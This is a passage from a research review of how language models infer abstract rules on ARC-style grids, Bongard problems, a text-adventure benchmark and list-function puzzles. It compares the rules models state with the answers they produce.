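| Chosen at random | 52 | 66 | 76 |
| Close in every position | 78 | 84 | 86 |
| Close in some positions only | 48 | 69 | 75 |
| Not close in any position | 46 | 49 | 61 |

Close examples clearly helped, though the benefit was partly local. After GPT-4o solved a test case with their help, its accuracy on other cases within distance 1 could exceed 90%, but in one setting it fell to about 50% over the whole range of inputs. A model that had found the rule should have been able to apply it to all of them.

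Similarity still doesn't fully explain the results. The example 3 3 7 → 10 10 7 does not contain the answer for 3 4 7, which is 11 11 7. To work that out from the example, a model has to know that raising the second number by one raises the first two outputs by one and leaves the third alone, which is most of the rule. GPT-4o also solved about half of the cases for which it had no close example, and guessing five numbers would almost never succeed. In the spoiled-example experiment, spoiling one of the three examples at random eliminated more than three-quarters of GPT-4o's correct answers. If each answer had depended only on the nearest example, most would have survived, because the spoiled example would usually have been a different one. GPT-4o seems to have combined information from several examples into something more general than a copy, though less general than the true rule.

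### Rules beside grids

*MIRAGE* obtained rules and answers from separate prompts. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked for both in a single response. They used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles meant to be easy for people, which covers 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, presenting the grids either as rows of digits or as images.

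The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule expresses the concept that the puzzle's designers intended. An unintended rule fits the examples without expressing that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. Four annotators independently classified 192 rules and agreed on 84.8% of them on average (a kappa of 0.70).

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule fits the examples but is not the intended one, so it counts as unintended, and it gave the wrong grid on the test. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples.

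The table gives percentages of the 480 test grids, for models that could run Python code. The rule figures for text follow from the researchers' reported breakdown.

| Model | Correct grid, text | Intended rule, text | Correct grid, image | Intended rule, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

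When the grids were given as text, o3 and Gemini produced a correct grid much more often than they stated the intended rule. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Many of these o3 rules depended on the numbers that stood for colours, such as treating the colour with the largest number as special. People saw images, so they could not have used such a rule, and nobody has tested whether they would if they saw digits. The comparison is also incomplete because the original study recorded people's rules only when their grids were correct, and about 19% of those rules were too unclear to classify.

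When the tasks were given as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, the reverse of the result with text. They often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, and the annotators found visual errors in 49% of o3's responses and 77% of Gemini's. Beger and colleagues note that studies of Bongard problems also suggest that models have more trouble with vision than with reasoning. Grid accuracy therefore overstates how often a model has found the concept when tasks are given as text and understates it when they are given as images.

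The annotators also checked whether each grid matched its stated rule. In text, it did in 98.1% of o3's responses, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. The figures for images were similar, although there the annotators had to decide whether a mismatch arose because the model misread the picture or because it didn't follow the rule.

The agreement extends to wrong answers. About half of o3's incorrect grids in text came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples but failed on the test grid. When the rule and grid are both right, they could agree by coincidence, because any two sound methods lead to the same grid. A wrong grid is much less likely to match a peculiar rule by chance. The rule and grid must at least have had a common origin, and Beger and colleagues reasonably treat the rules as a fair guide to how the models solved the puzzles.

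Even if the rule and the grid have a common origin, one may not have caused the other. These models reason at length before they write the final response, which contains both, so o3 could have chosen the grid first and then described it. Editing the rule in the final response would not be a clean test, because the earlier reasoning would still contain its own version of the rule. An experimenter would have to change the rule wherever it appears, or pass the rule alone to a fresh copy of the model, to test a reasoning model properly.

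The rules o3 stated also varied more between runs than the correctness of its answers did. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids. o3 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 81% of them, but its rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54%. Some extra variation is expected because there are more classes of rule than of answer. Even so, o3 must sometimes have got the same result with different kinds of rule, so a single run gives only a partial picture of how it solves the puzzle.

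### Acting on a rule

People who work out a rule can usually act on it. *Hero's Journey*, a benchmark by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), tests whether language models can do the same in a text adventure game. A warrior has to defeat a guardian, and only the right weapon works. A hidden rule determines the right weapon from the guardian's class and role, and the player must infer that rule from accounts of earlier warriors.

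In one task, class and role each add to the size of the weapon. If a ranger counts for 2 and a berserker for 1, a guardian who is both needs a weapon of size 3. In another, class determines the size and role determines the colour. Two more tasks use conditions and exceptions. Four parallel tasks instead hide a step of the procedure, such as a ritual the warrior must perform before buying anything.

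The researchers scored each player in two ways. For rule verbalisation, the player describes the rule and a language model grades the description from 0 to 2, which the results rescale to run from 0 to 1. This judge agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. For efficient action, they multiplied the player's success rate by

$$\frac{n/t - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $t$ is the number of attempts the player needed and $n$ is the number that would guarantee success by working through every option. Success on the first attempt earns 1, and success on the last possible attempt earns 0.

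The correlation between the two scores was 0.54 across six models and eight tasks, and 0.85 for seven human players. People who missed the rule generally played inefficiently. Among the models, the correlation was higher for the weapon tasks (0.72) than for the procedures (0.36).

These correlations have the same limitation as those of Liu and colleagues, because the models described the rule in a separate prompt and did not need the description to play. Stronger models probably also do better at both things, and easier tasks raise both scores, which would produce a correlation even if no model ever consulted a rule. The figure for people comes from a very small group. Individual results are more informative:

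| Player | Task | Verbalisation | Efficient action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Class sets size, role sets colour | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Class sets size, role sets colour | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| People | Class sets size, with one exception | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Class sets size, with one exception | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Class sets the extra step, role sets its position | 0.42 | 0.03 |

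GPT-OSS-120B could partly describe the rule for a procedure but almost never acted on it efficiently. Gemini played fairly well, though its descriptions showed no sign of the rule.

Some success without a rule is just luck, and the scoring formula is generous to it. A player who tries the $n$ options in random order is equally likely to succeed on any attempt from the first to the last, so the average score is

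$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}}{n - 1}.$$

A systematic guesser would score 0.42 with three options, 0.36 with four and 0.29 with six. Llama 4 did about the same, scoring 0.42 on a procedure task with three options and 0.30 on a weapon task with six, and its verbalisation score was zero on both. Gemini's 0.60 on a task with four options needs another explanation.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models may copy from the accounts. If the accounts show two different weapons and one is right, a player who guesses between them will succeed half the time. If they show six, the chance is one in six. More evidence therefore makes copying less effective, though it should help a player who is looking for the rule.

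They used this difference in an experiment with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. For each task, they worked out the smallest set of accounts that determines the rule, then gave the models none of it, a third, two-thirds, all of it, or twice as many accounts. On four of the eight tasks, scores mostly rose until the accounts were sufficient and then levelled off. Rule learning would produce this pattern, because further examples don't help someone who already has the rule. On the weapon task with conditions, scores peaked early and then fell with more accounts, much as they would for a player who copies.

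The experiment changes the evidence but not the stated rule. It shows that on some tasks the models' success depends on information that identifies the rule, but it doesn't show whether a model's written statement of the rule influences how it plays. Zheng and colleagues leave more direct causal tests to future work.

Carrying out the plan was also difficult. When GPT-5.4-mini only had to name the right procedure, its accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than its efficiency score in the game. A model that has found the rule can therefore still score low on action, just as it can on verbalisation.

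### Rules that nobody states

People follow many rules they cannot put into words. A native English speaker will say "a big red ball" and reject "a red big ball", but usually cannot explain the order. Similarly, a model that fails to state a rule may still have learned it.

GPT-5.4-mini's result on the size-and-colour task supports this reply. The right weapon for a new guardian never appears in the accounts on that task, so the model could not have copied it. With nine possible weapons, random tries would score about 0.23, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.93. Its descriptions scored only 0.60, so it must have been better at working out how class and role contribute, at least for the test cases, than at explaining it.

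*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a network can learn a general rule without being able to state it. The researchers wrote a generator for ConceptARC-style puzzles and made 1,600 new ones, each with three examples and ten test inputs. One of the systems they trained on these puzzles was VARC, a small network that reads and writes only grids. It stores what it learns about each puzzle as a list of numbers, called an embedding. VARC solved all ten test inputs for only 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples of each, but for 58.3% when it had 24. Getting ten new grids exactly right is good evidence that it had learned a general rule.

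They also recorded the hidden state of Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, after it had read the three examples but before it wrote anything. The hidden state is the set of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer, and they averaged it over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. At the best layer, 73.4% of the time, two puzzles that apply the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar hidden states than two that apply different operations. Chance would give 50%. When the researchers compared only puzzles whose grids looked alike, the figure was still 71.6%. So Qwen's hidden state contained some information about what the puzzle required before it started writing.

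This is far from a complete rule, because knowing that something has to move doesn't tell a solver which object to move or how far. The hidden states carried much less information about which objects to act on. Qwen's answers were accordingly inconsistent. It solved at least one of the ten test inputs for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. Its average accuracy was 63%. If each answer had an independent 63% chance of being right, it would have solved all ten only about 1% of the time. It therefore seems to have had a reliable method for some puzzles, and for many others a method that worked only on certain inputs.

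The reply weakens the claim that models do not learn rules, which Li and colleagues came close to making, but it gives no more reason to trust the rules that models state. If GPT-5.4-mini chooses weapons by a rule that it cannot put into words, then its description does not give the rule it uses, and editing that description may have no effect on what the model does.

It is also uncertain whether Qwen uses the information in its hidden states. Mondorf and colleagues call their evidence correlational and propose an intervention to test this. It would shift the hidden state for a recolouring puzzle towards the region for movement puzzles, to see whether the model starts to move objects instead of recolouring them.

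## 2024 to 2025: finding rules in Bongard problems

ARC grids can be written as rows of digits, which give a language model every cell exactly. A Bongard problem consists of twelve drawings, so the model has to detect a feature before it can use it in a rule. The relevant feature also changes from one problem to the next. In problem 19, the shapes on one side have a horizontal neck and the shapes on the other side have a vertical one. Someone describing one of these drawings by itself would have little reason to mention the neck.

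Testing a rule is also harder. Solvers for list puzzles could run a program on the seen examples, but ordinary code can't tell whether a drawing has a neck unless somebody writes a neck detector. Usually only a vision-language model is available to judge whether a drawing fits the rule, and it may be the same model that proposed the rule. A model that fails to solve a problem may be unable to recognize the relevant feature, may recognize it when asked but never propose a rule about it, or may propose the right rule but choose a worse one.

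### Captions in place of photographs

One way around the difficulty is to turn each image into text and give the text to a language model. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried this with photographs in *Bongard-OpenWorld*. Their benchmark has about 1,010 problems, each with six photographs that show a concept, such as "animals are running", and six that do not. The solver must decide whether new photographs show the concept. The negative photographs share part of the concept, so a solver that notices only the animals will make mistakes. About a quarter of the concepts need some general knowledge, for example "a building in US capital".

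The researchers built three systems that combine a vision-language model with a language model. In the simplest, the vision-language model captions each photograph and the language model uses only the captions. In the second, the language model can query for more details over several rounds. The third extracts concepts from the captions and updates them with logical operations, querying the vision-language model along the way.

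The simplest system gives the language model captions instead of the example images, so any detail missing from a caption is lost. Further questions about the images can recover some of these details, but the model must already have identified running as possibly relevant before it asks which animals are running.

People got 91% of the answers right, where guessing would get 50%. The best automatic method, a network called SNAIL, got 64%. It learns from many similar problems and does not write a rule. Wu and colleagues report that similar content on the two sides of a problem could still confuse the systems built on language models.

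### One hundred problems, four tests

By 2024, several vision-language models could take a whole Bongard problem as one image. Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2025), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, tested eight of them on Bongard's original 100 problems, in four settings:

- In the free-answer setting, the model sees all twelve drawings, describes them step by step and states a rule for each side.
- In multiple choice, it picks the right pair of rules from a list. One version of the list has all 100 pairs and the other has ten.
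- In the sorting test, the researchers give it the two true rules and one drawing at a time, and it says which rule the drawing fits.
- In the listing test, it writes 20 different pairs of rules that might separate the sides. It passes if the right pair is among them.

Each model attempted every problem three times, except that o1 sorted the drawings only once and every model wrote only one list. The table gives the number of problems passed out of 100. To pass the sorting test, a model had to place each of the twelve drawings correctly in at least two of its three attempts.

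| Model | Free answer | Choice of 100 | Choice of 10 | Sorting | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 | 24 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 | 24 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 | 30 | 46 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 | 16 | 49 |
| Qwen2VL | 14 | 11 | 66 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 | 22 | 42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 32 |

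GPT-4o graded the written rules by comparing them with Bongard's own. Two human experts independently graded 696 of the answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them 91% of the time. The standard was fairly strict, and one example in the grading prompt marks "circle" against "non-circle" as wrong when the official answer is circle against triangle, even though the rejected answer separates the drawings. Wüst and colleagues accept that the grader may have rejected some valid rules, but note that Bongard chose his drawings to convey a particular rule.

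Grading errors matter more in the listing test. If GPT-4o judged each pair separately and wrongly accepted 1% of the bad ones, a list of 20 bad pairs would pass 18% of the time. A model could also pass by listing contrasts that are common in Bongard problems, such as large and small or outlined and solid, while barely using the drawings. LLaVA-OneVision solved almost no problems but listed the right rule for 32. Having models write lists without seeing the drawings would show how many passes came from such guesses, but the researchers do not report this control.

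### How well people do

The researchers also recruited people online and analysed the answers of the 20 who completed the study properly. These participants worked through problems 2 to 100 in three sessions of about half an hour each, or less than a minute per problem. On average they solved 47 of the 99 problems, and the best participant solved 68.

The average participant was therefore only slightly ahead of o1. But these online participants may not have been trying very hard. They solved 20 of the first 49 problems, while in an earlier laboratory study by Depeweg and colleagues, the five people who attempted every problem solved 42 of 49 on average. The laboratory participants were university students, and they could not skip a problem until they had spent two minutes on it. The online participants gave up after 49 seconds on average. So o1 probably did much worse than the students.

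o1 and the participants also solved different problems. On those that require a geometric concept, such as a triangle or a convex shape, o1 solved 77% and people 54%. On problems about spatial relations, o1 solved 17% and people 46%. None of the 20 people solved problem 4, which contrasts convex and concave shapes, while o1 solved it in two of its three attempts. Wüst and colleagues suggest that some participants did not know such concepts. A person who can see the difference but lacks a word for it may fail too.

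Ninety-five of the 99 problems were solved by at least one person. The eight models together, with three attempts each, solved 66 of the 100 at least once.

### Rules that o1 could state but not apply

If a model solved a problem by thinking of a rule and checking it against every drawing, it should also pass the sorting and listing tests for that problem. o1 often didn't. It solved 44 problems in at least two of its three attempts, and the researchers' counts imply the following breakdown:

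| Result in the other tests | Of the 44 problems solved | Of the 56 not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Listed the rule and sorted the drawings | 14 | 6 |
| Listed the rule only | 26 | 26 |
| Sorted the drawings only | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 22 |

For 28 of the 44 solved problems, o1 stated the right rule but misplaced at least one drawing when given that rule. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models guess a likely rule from the whole set of drawings without applying it to each one.

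A more innocent explanation is that the standard of twelve correct answers out of twelve was too strict, but allowing one mistake would still leave 22 of the 28 mismatches. On problems 14, 18 and 96, o1 gave the right rule in all three attempts but sorted only six of the twelve drawings correctly, which is no better than guessing.

Some rules are also hard to apply to one drawing at a time. In Problem 2, which is about size, o1 stated the rule every time but sorted only nine drawings correctly, perhaps because a figure shown alone can't be compared with others. The researchers partly tested whether presentation mattered by giving GPT-4o and Claude each free-answer problem as twelve separate images instead of one large one. The number of problems each model solved without being able to sort the drawings hardly changed. This shows that the single large image was not the cause, but the sorting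 test still gave the models no other drawings for comparison.

Problem 16 shows how a model can choose the right rule without being able to see what it describes. The spirals on one side turn clockwise, and those on the other turn counterclockwise. o1 never found this rule by itself, but it picked the rule from the list of 100 in all three attempts. In the sorting test, it got the direction of six spirals right and six wrong. GPT-4o and Qwen2VL called every spiral clockwise. o1 could have picked the rule without knowing which way any spiral turned, because an option about spirals stands out when all the drawings show them, and the option already gives the direction for each side. Multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can apply the rule it picks.

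Problem 8 shows the reverse. The drawings in the left set have their shapes on the right, and those in the right set have theirs on the left. Of the 20 people, 18 solved it. No model solved it in any attempt, and none included the rule in its list of 20. But when asked whether the shape in a single drawing was on the left or the right, seven of the eight models were correct every time, and Claude was correct 94% of the time. The models could identify the feature but did not propose it as the rule. Perhaps this was because "left" and "right" already named the two sets. Even when given ten options that included the rule, o1 chose it in only one of three attempts.

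### Choosing from a list

o1 did not solve 56 of the problems, but when it could make 20 guesses, it wrote down the right rule for 32 of them. Wang and colleagues could pick out a good rule on ARC by running programs, but a Bongard solver needs a model that can recognise the right rule from the drawings.

In *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025) showed each model a Bongard problem with a proposed solution and asked whether the solution was correct. On the original 100 problems, GPT-4o accepted the true rule 87 times and rejected a false one 79 times. At those rates, if GPT-4o checked a list of 20 rules with one right answer, it would usually accept the right one along with about four of the 19 wrong ones, and something else would have to choose among the five.

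Checking a model's own guesses would probably be harder than this test, because the false rules here came from unrelated problems, while a model's wrong guesses are likely to fit most of the drawings. Some models also accepted far too many false rules. Pixtral 12B, a small open model, accepted 92 of the true rules but rejected only 27 of the false ones.

A checker can still be useful if it sorts some drawings incorrectly. It only has to score the right rule above the other candidates, which it may do despite a few random errors. The sorting results for o1 apply a strict standard, and a system that compared rules by the number of drawings they fitted might work with less accurate sorting.

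### Seven ways to present a problem

Małkiński and colleagues also compared seven ways to prompt a model for a rule. The direct way is to show the whole problem and ask for the difference between the sides. In the descriptive strategy, the model describes each drawing in a separate conversation and then answers from the twelve descriptions, without the images. In the contrastive strategy, it compares six pairs of drawings, one from each side, and answers from the six comparisons. The other four strategies vary the descriptive and contrastive ones, either by keeping all the steps in one conversation or by adding the full image at the end.

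The researchers used photographs as well as drawings. Models had done better on photographs of everyday scenes, which could have been because line drawings are unfamiliar to models trained mostly on photographs, or because the concepts in Bongard's problems are harder. To find out which, the researchers made Bongard-RWR, a set of 60 problems that express Bongard's abstract concepts in photographs. GPT-4o first suggested real-world versions of each concept and selected pictures from an image library. This produced 12 usable problems without human changes. The researchers picked better pictures for another 24 and made the remaining 24 by hand, sometimes building a scene and photographing it.

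The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model stated the right rule. "Whole" is the direct strategy and "described" is the descriptive one. The everyday photographs come from 100 Bongard-OpenWorld problems.

| Model | Drawings, whole | Drawings, described | Abstract photos, whole | Abstract photos, described | Everyday photos, whole | Everyday photos, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
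| GPT-4o | 17 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 40 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 15 | 2 | 8 | 21 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 21 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 19 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 53 |

Four models voted on whether each answer was correct, and an answer counted as correct if at least two accepted it. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's answers and disagreed with the vote only once, though they did not look closely at answers that all four models had rejected.

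Describing the images first helped in almost every case, sometimes by a lot. This is surprising, because a model that describes each drawing in isolation cannot know what to look for. The researchers think describing first suits these models because they have mostly learned to caption single images. The direct prompt also asked for a short answer, so part of the benefit may come from writing more before answering. Wüst and colleagues asked for step-by-step descriptions in the same response as the rule, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 31 of the same 100 problems, compared with 13 for the direct strategy here. The two studies used different graders, but the wording of the prompt may well explain much of the difference.

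Adding the full image to the descriptions changed scores modestly. On the drawings, GPT-4o's score rose from 17 to 22 and Claude's from 19 to 22, but on the everyday photographs Claude's fell from 53 to 46. Either the descriptions already contained most of the relevant details, or the models could not recover the missing ones from the image.

Comparing pairs worked worse than describing single images for nearly every model. GPT-4o dropped from 17 to 10 on the drawings. People often solve these problems by comparing images across the two sides, but two drawings can differ in dozens of ways, and only a difference that recurs across the pairs matters.

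### From drawings to photographs

Models mostly found concepts harder to identify in photographs than in Bongard's drawings, which suggests that their failures on the drawings weren't only due to having seen few line drawings. Across all models and strategies, there were 22 concepts that some model identified in the drawings but none identified in the photographs. The reverse was true of only four concepts, and the photographic versions of three of those differed from the drawings in ways that may have made them easier.

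Małkiński and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with abstract reasoning, not with the type of image. Their results are strong evidence that line drawings are not the main obstacle, but photographs introduce difficulties of their own. Problem 3 contrasts outlined figures with solid ones. In the photographic version, both sides include a red coffee cup on a saucer, and the relevant detail is the colour of the saucer's rim. Claude answered that one side showed practical objects and the other decorative ones. That is a poor rule, but the right one would have been impossible to find from a caption that mentioned only a cup and saucer.

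The researchers also tried versions of the photographs in greyscale or cropped to squares. When the small model InternVL2-8B had to assign two new images to the correct sides, square images raised its score from 16 to 29 out of 60, which was still no better than guessing. The concepts were the same, so some of its failures on the originals must have been visual.

Thirty people, mostly university students and staff, stated the right rule for 65% of these problems on average. The lowest-scoring participant solved 23, about as many as all the models and strategies combined. A successor, *Bongard-RWR+* (2025), also uses real-world images to represent fine-grained concepts from Bongard problems.

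With everyday photographs, models were much better at sorting images than at stating rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each assigned both new photographs correctly in 96 of 100 problems from Bongard-OpenWorld. Claude stated the rule correctly in 10 or 53 problems, depending on the strategy, and Gemini in 13 or 32. An incomplete rule that the graders might reject is often enough to sort two photographs. The gap of more than 40 problems means that many correct assignments probably did not depend on a rule the graders would have accepted. The sorting prompt asked for an explanation and a concept with each assignment, but the score counted only the assignment.

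The 96% score does not show that models had overtaken people, for whom Wu and colleagues reported 91%, because Małkiński's team used a sample of the problems and told the models that the two photographs belonged to different sides. The team also takes the rise from 64% to 96% as a sign that models which process images and text together beat systems that caption first and reason afterwards. However, SNAIL, which scored the 64%, was not a captioning system, and the models compared with it were newer and much larger. In the team's own experiments, captioning first usually worked better for obtaining a rule.

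### Perception or reasoning

Perception is clearly the obstacle in some problems. Problem 55 shows a shape with a cavity and a small circle beside it, and the rule depends on whether the circle is to the left or right of the cavity as seen from inside the shape. In the sorting test, the models' answers mostly followed the circle's position on the page, so the models seem to have ignored the cavity.

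In other problems, the models could recognize the relevant features. Problem 37 depends on whether a triangle or a circle is on top. GPT-4o sorted all twelve drawings correctly in each of three attempts, but it never found the rule in the free-answer setting and did not include it among its 20 hypotheses.

A model can also reach the right verdict by faulty steps. Problem 29 separates images with more small shapes inside a large figure from those with more outside it. The models' verdicts were mostly right, but Wüst and colleagues found that only Claude had counted the shapes correctly. A model can answer from a rough impression of where most of the shapes are, so a correct verdict does not prove that it followed the rule as written.

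The totals do not show clearly how many of o1's failures were due to perception. o1 failed the sorting test on 48 of the 56 problems it did not solve (86%), so poor perception seems to be a factor, but it also failed the test on 28 of the 44 it did solve (64%). A model can recognise from a general impression that a problem is about spirals or symmetry and guess the rest of the rule.

Failure on the same problem can look like a failure of perception in one study and of reasoning in another. In problem 75, the rule is whether a triangle is on the concave side of an arc. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) found that its models could handle triangles and concave shapes separately but never proposed the combination, and classed this as a failure to compose familiar concepts. In the tests by Wüst and colleagues, however, six of the eight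 models listed the right rule for problem 75, but none could sort its drawings much better than chance. For those six models, proposing the rule was apparently easier than applying it.

Langenfeld and colleagues attribute another failure to perception. In Problem 46, a triangle and a circle overlap, and the solver has to see which is on top. Thirteen of the 20 online participants solved it, but the models have trouble perceiving the depth.

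Poor perception therefore limits what current results can show about reasoning, especially for spatial relations, but better perception would not be enough. Problems 8 and 37 show that models may also need help finding the relevant feature. The sorting test specifies which feature to examine, but a model proposing a rule has to notice it unprompted among everything else in twelve drawings.

### Solutions in the training data

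Bongard's drawings and their official solutions have been on public websites for years, and Wüst and colleagues warn that the models may have seen them in training. A model that had memorized a solution could state the rule without finding it in the drawings. This would explain why o1 could state many rules that it could not apply.

Langenfeld and colleagues tested for memorisation by swapping the two sides, so that the positive drawings became negative. They gave the models the true rule and ten labelled drawings and asked them to classify the other two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy was 83.5% before the swap and 83.8% after it, and GPT-4o's was 77.5% before and 77.1% after. The models had evidently not just memorised which side each drawing belongs to. But because they were given the rule, the test could not show whether they remembered it, which is a greater concern when the task is to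 state the rule.

The pattern of failures is better evidence that the models did not simply recite the solutions. No model produced the rule for problem 8, although it is as easy to memorise as any other and appears in the same published list. Memory may still have helped with particular problems. That would also fit the fall in scores on Bongard-RWR, because its photographs were new and a model could not have recognised them as old puzzles.

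### The latest scores

Langenfeld's paper, from February 2026, also gives newer results for the original problems. A rule counted only if two human raters both accepted it. GPT-4o solved 24 of problems 2 to 100, close to its score in the earlier study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44, compared with the human average of 47, and reached 51 when the researchers added programs to check its rules. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

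## 2025 to 2026: which stage of the search fails

List puzzles require no perception, so hypothesis search can fail on them only when proposing a rule, choosing among the proposals, or turning one into a program. Parab and colleagues measured these stages separately. They ran the pipeline of Wang and colleagues, with GPT-4o in every role, on the 100 list rules for which Rule and colleagues had human data.

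Like the human participants, the system made eleven predictions for each rule, the first before seeing any examples and the last after seeing ten. For each prediction, it started a new search, generating 64 hypotheses, condensing them into eight summaries and turning those into programs. Parab and colleagues counted a maximum of 257 model calls per prediction, which allows three versions of each program. Their appendix allows four, which would raise the maximum to 321.

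Another language model graded the hypotheses against the description of the true rule. GPT-4o proposed at least one correct rule in 46.4% of trials, and a correct rule remained after the summary in 34.5%. Yet the system got the held-out answer right in 62.0% of trials.

The first figure understates GPT-4o's ability to propose rules, because the model had no examples in one trial out of eleven, and after one or two examples several rules often fit equally well. The last figure is based on lenient scoring. When several programs tied for the best score on the seen examples, the trial counted as correct if any of them gave the right answer. Averaged over the tied programs, accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 52.1% for people.

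GPT-4o scored 35.9% when it wrote a program directly from the examples. Parab and colleagues credit the English hypotheses with the difference, but this baseline wrote one program and never revised it, while the search could test up to 256. Wang and colleagues gave both methods 64 programs on list puzzles, so their ten-point gain is a better measure of what the English hypotheses add.

### Right answers without a right rule

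The table sorts the trials by what happened at each stage. "Fits" means that a program got every seen example right.

| Correct English rule | Fits, answer right | Fits, answer wrong | Doesn't fit, answer right | Doesn't fit, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the eight summaries | 1,804 | 36 | 14 | 42 |
| Among the 64, but lost in the summary | 449 | 49 | 52 | 115 |
| Nowhere | 299 | 740 | 793 | 1,116 |

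These counts add up to 5,509, nine more than the 5,500 trials in five runs of 100 rules with eleven predictions each, but the error is too small to matter.

The system answered correctly 95.9% of the time when the summaries included a correct rule, and 37.0% of the time when there was no correct rule anywhere. The correct answers without a correct rule are the 299 and 793 trials in the bottom row, which together make up 19.9% of all trials.

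In about a fifth of trials, 1,092 in all, GPT-4o wrote a program that passed the held-out test without stating a correct hypothesis. In 793 of these trials, the program had failed at least one seen example, so it did not contain the rule and happened to get one new list right. In the other 299, 5.4% of all trials, the program fit every seen example and the new list. The grader also judged that 45.4% of the programs that passed the held-out test did not implement the true rule.

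GPT-4o wrote the programs from only the eight summaries and the examples in its prompt. In 1,593 of the 3,411 successful trials (47%), the grader had rejected all eight summaries. Anyone who took a summary as the explanation of those answers would have learned a wrong rule. As in the original pipeline, GPT-4o could make up for a bad summary by looking at the examples.

Mistakes by the grader could inflate these figures. It was told to accept a hypothesis only if it "exactly matches the meaning" of one reference description. If it rejected a loosely worded but sound rule and the program then worked, the trial would be counted as a success without a correct rule. Accepting a wrong rule would deflate the figures, and with 64 hypotheses per trial, this could happen often. A grader that wrongly accepted 1% of bad rules would accept at least one in 47% of the trials that had no correct rule.

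The counts suggest that it seldom made that second mistake. In every trial where it rejected all 64 hypotheses, it also rejected all eight summaries. If it had been lenient at random, it would have accepted a few of them. It is therefore more likely to have been consistently too strict, and the true share of successes without a correct rule is probably below 19.9%. Parab and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest using human graders to address it.

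### What a better proposer would be worth

Parab and colleagues identify the proposer as the main bottleneck. They report that the system succeeded in 91% of trials with a correct hypothesis and 37% of trials without one, an odds ratio of about 17.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much fixing each stage could help. If the summary never lost a correct rule, and the affected trials then succeeded as often as those in the top row, the system would solve about another 2.5% of all trials. If the proposer always found a correct rule, the same calculation gives a gain of about 32%. This is an upper limit, because many of the trials where the proposer failed involved hard rules or too few examples.

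Revision did little to make up for wrong hypotheses. It produced a program that fitted the seen examples in only 4.3% of those cases, and it mostly repaired coding errors. Trials that ended with a fitting program used about 50 revisions on average, compared with 136 for the others.

A correct rule in words is some evidence that the program is correct too. Among programs that fitted every seen example, 98% got the new list right if a correct rule was among the summaries, but only 29% did if GPT-4o had never proposed one. Part of that gap comes from the early trials, in which almost any program fits. Still, the gap suggests that a program that fits every seen example deserves less trust if its explanation is wrong.

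### The same wrong rule many times

The simplest way to improve a proposer is to draw more samples from it, but many of them repeat rules it has already proposed. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, counted the distinct rules GPT-4o-mini proposed for list puzzles it had failed to solve. They treated two rules as the same if their programs gave the same outputs. Eight samples contained 2.9 distinct rules on average, and 32 contained 7.9.

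Repeats occur because every sample starts from the same prompt, and the model has no record of its other attempts. If a rule has probability $p$ of appearing in one sample, the chance that it appears at least once in $K$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If a model proposes a wrong rule with probability $p = 0.5$ per sample, about 16 of 32 samples will contain that rule, while a correct rule with $p = 0.01$ has only a 27% chance of appearing at least once.

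Raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word), much as Ellis flattened the weights of his sentences. This makes unlikely tokens more likely everywhere, including in places where only one token is correct. Suppose a program has 100 such places, and at each the model gives the right token a probability of 99.9% and a single wrong one 0.1%. At temperature 1, the model gets all 100 right 90% of the time. At temperature 2, the right token's probability falls to 96.9%, and the model gets all 100 right only 4% of the time.

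Lee and colleagues tried seven temperatures from 0 to 2 on List Functions and MiniARC. Accuracy stopped improving at 1.0. At 1.67 and above, many responses no longer contained a usable Python function. Excluding the least probable tokens prevented this, but then the rules were no more varied than at 1.33.

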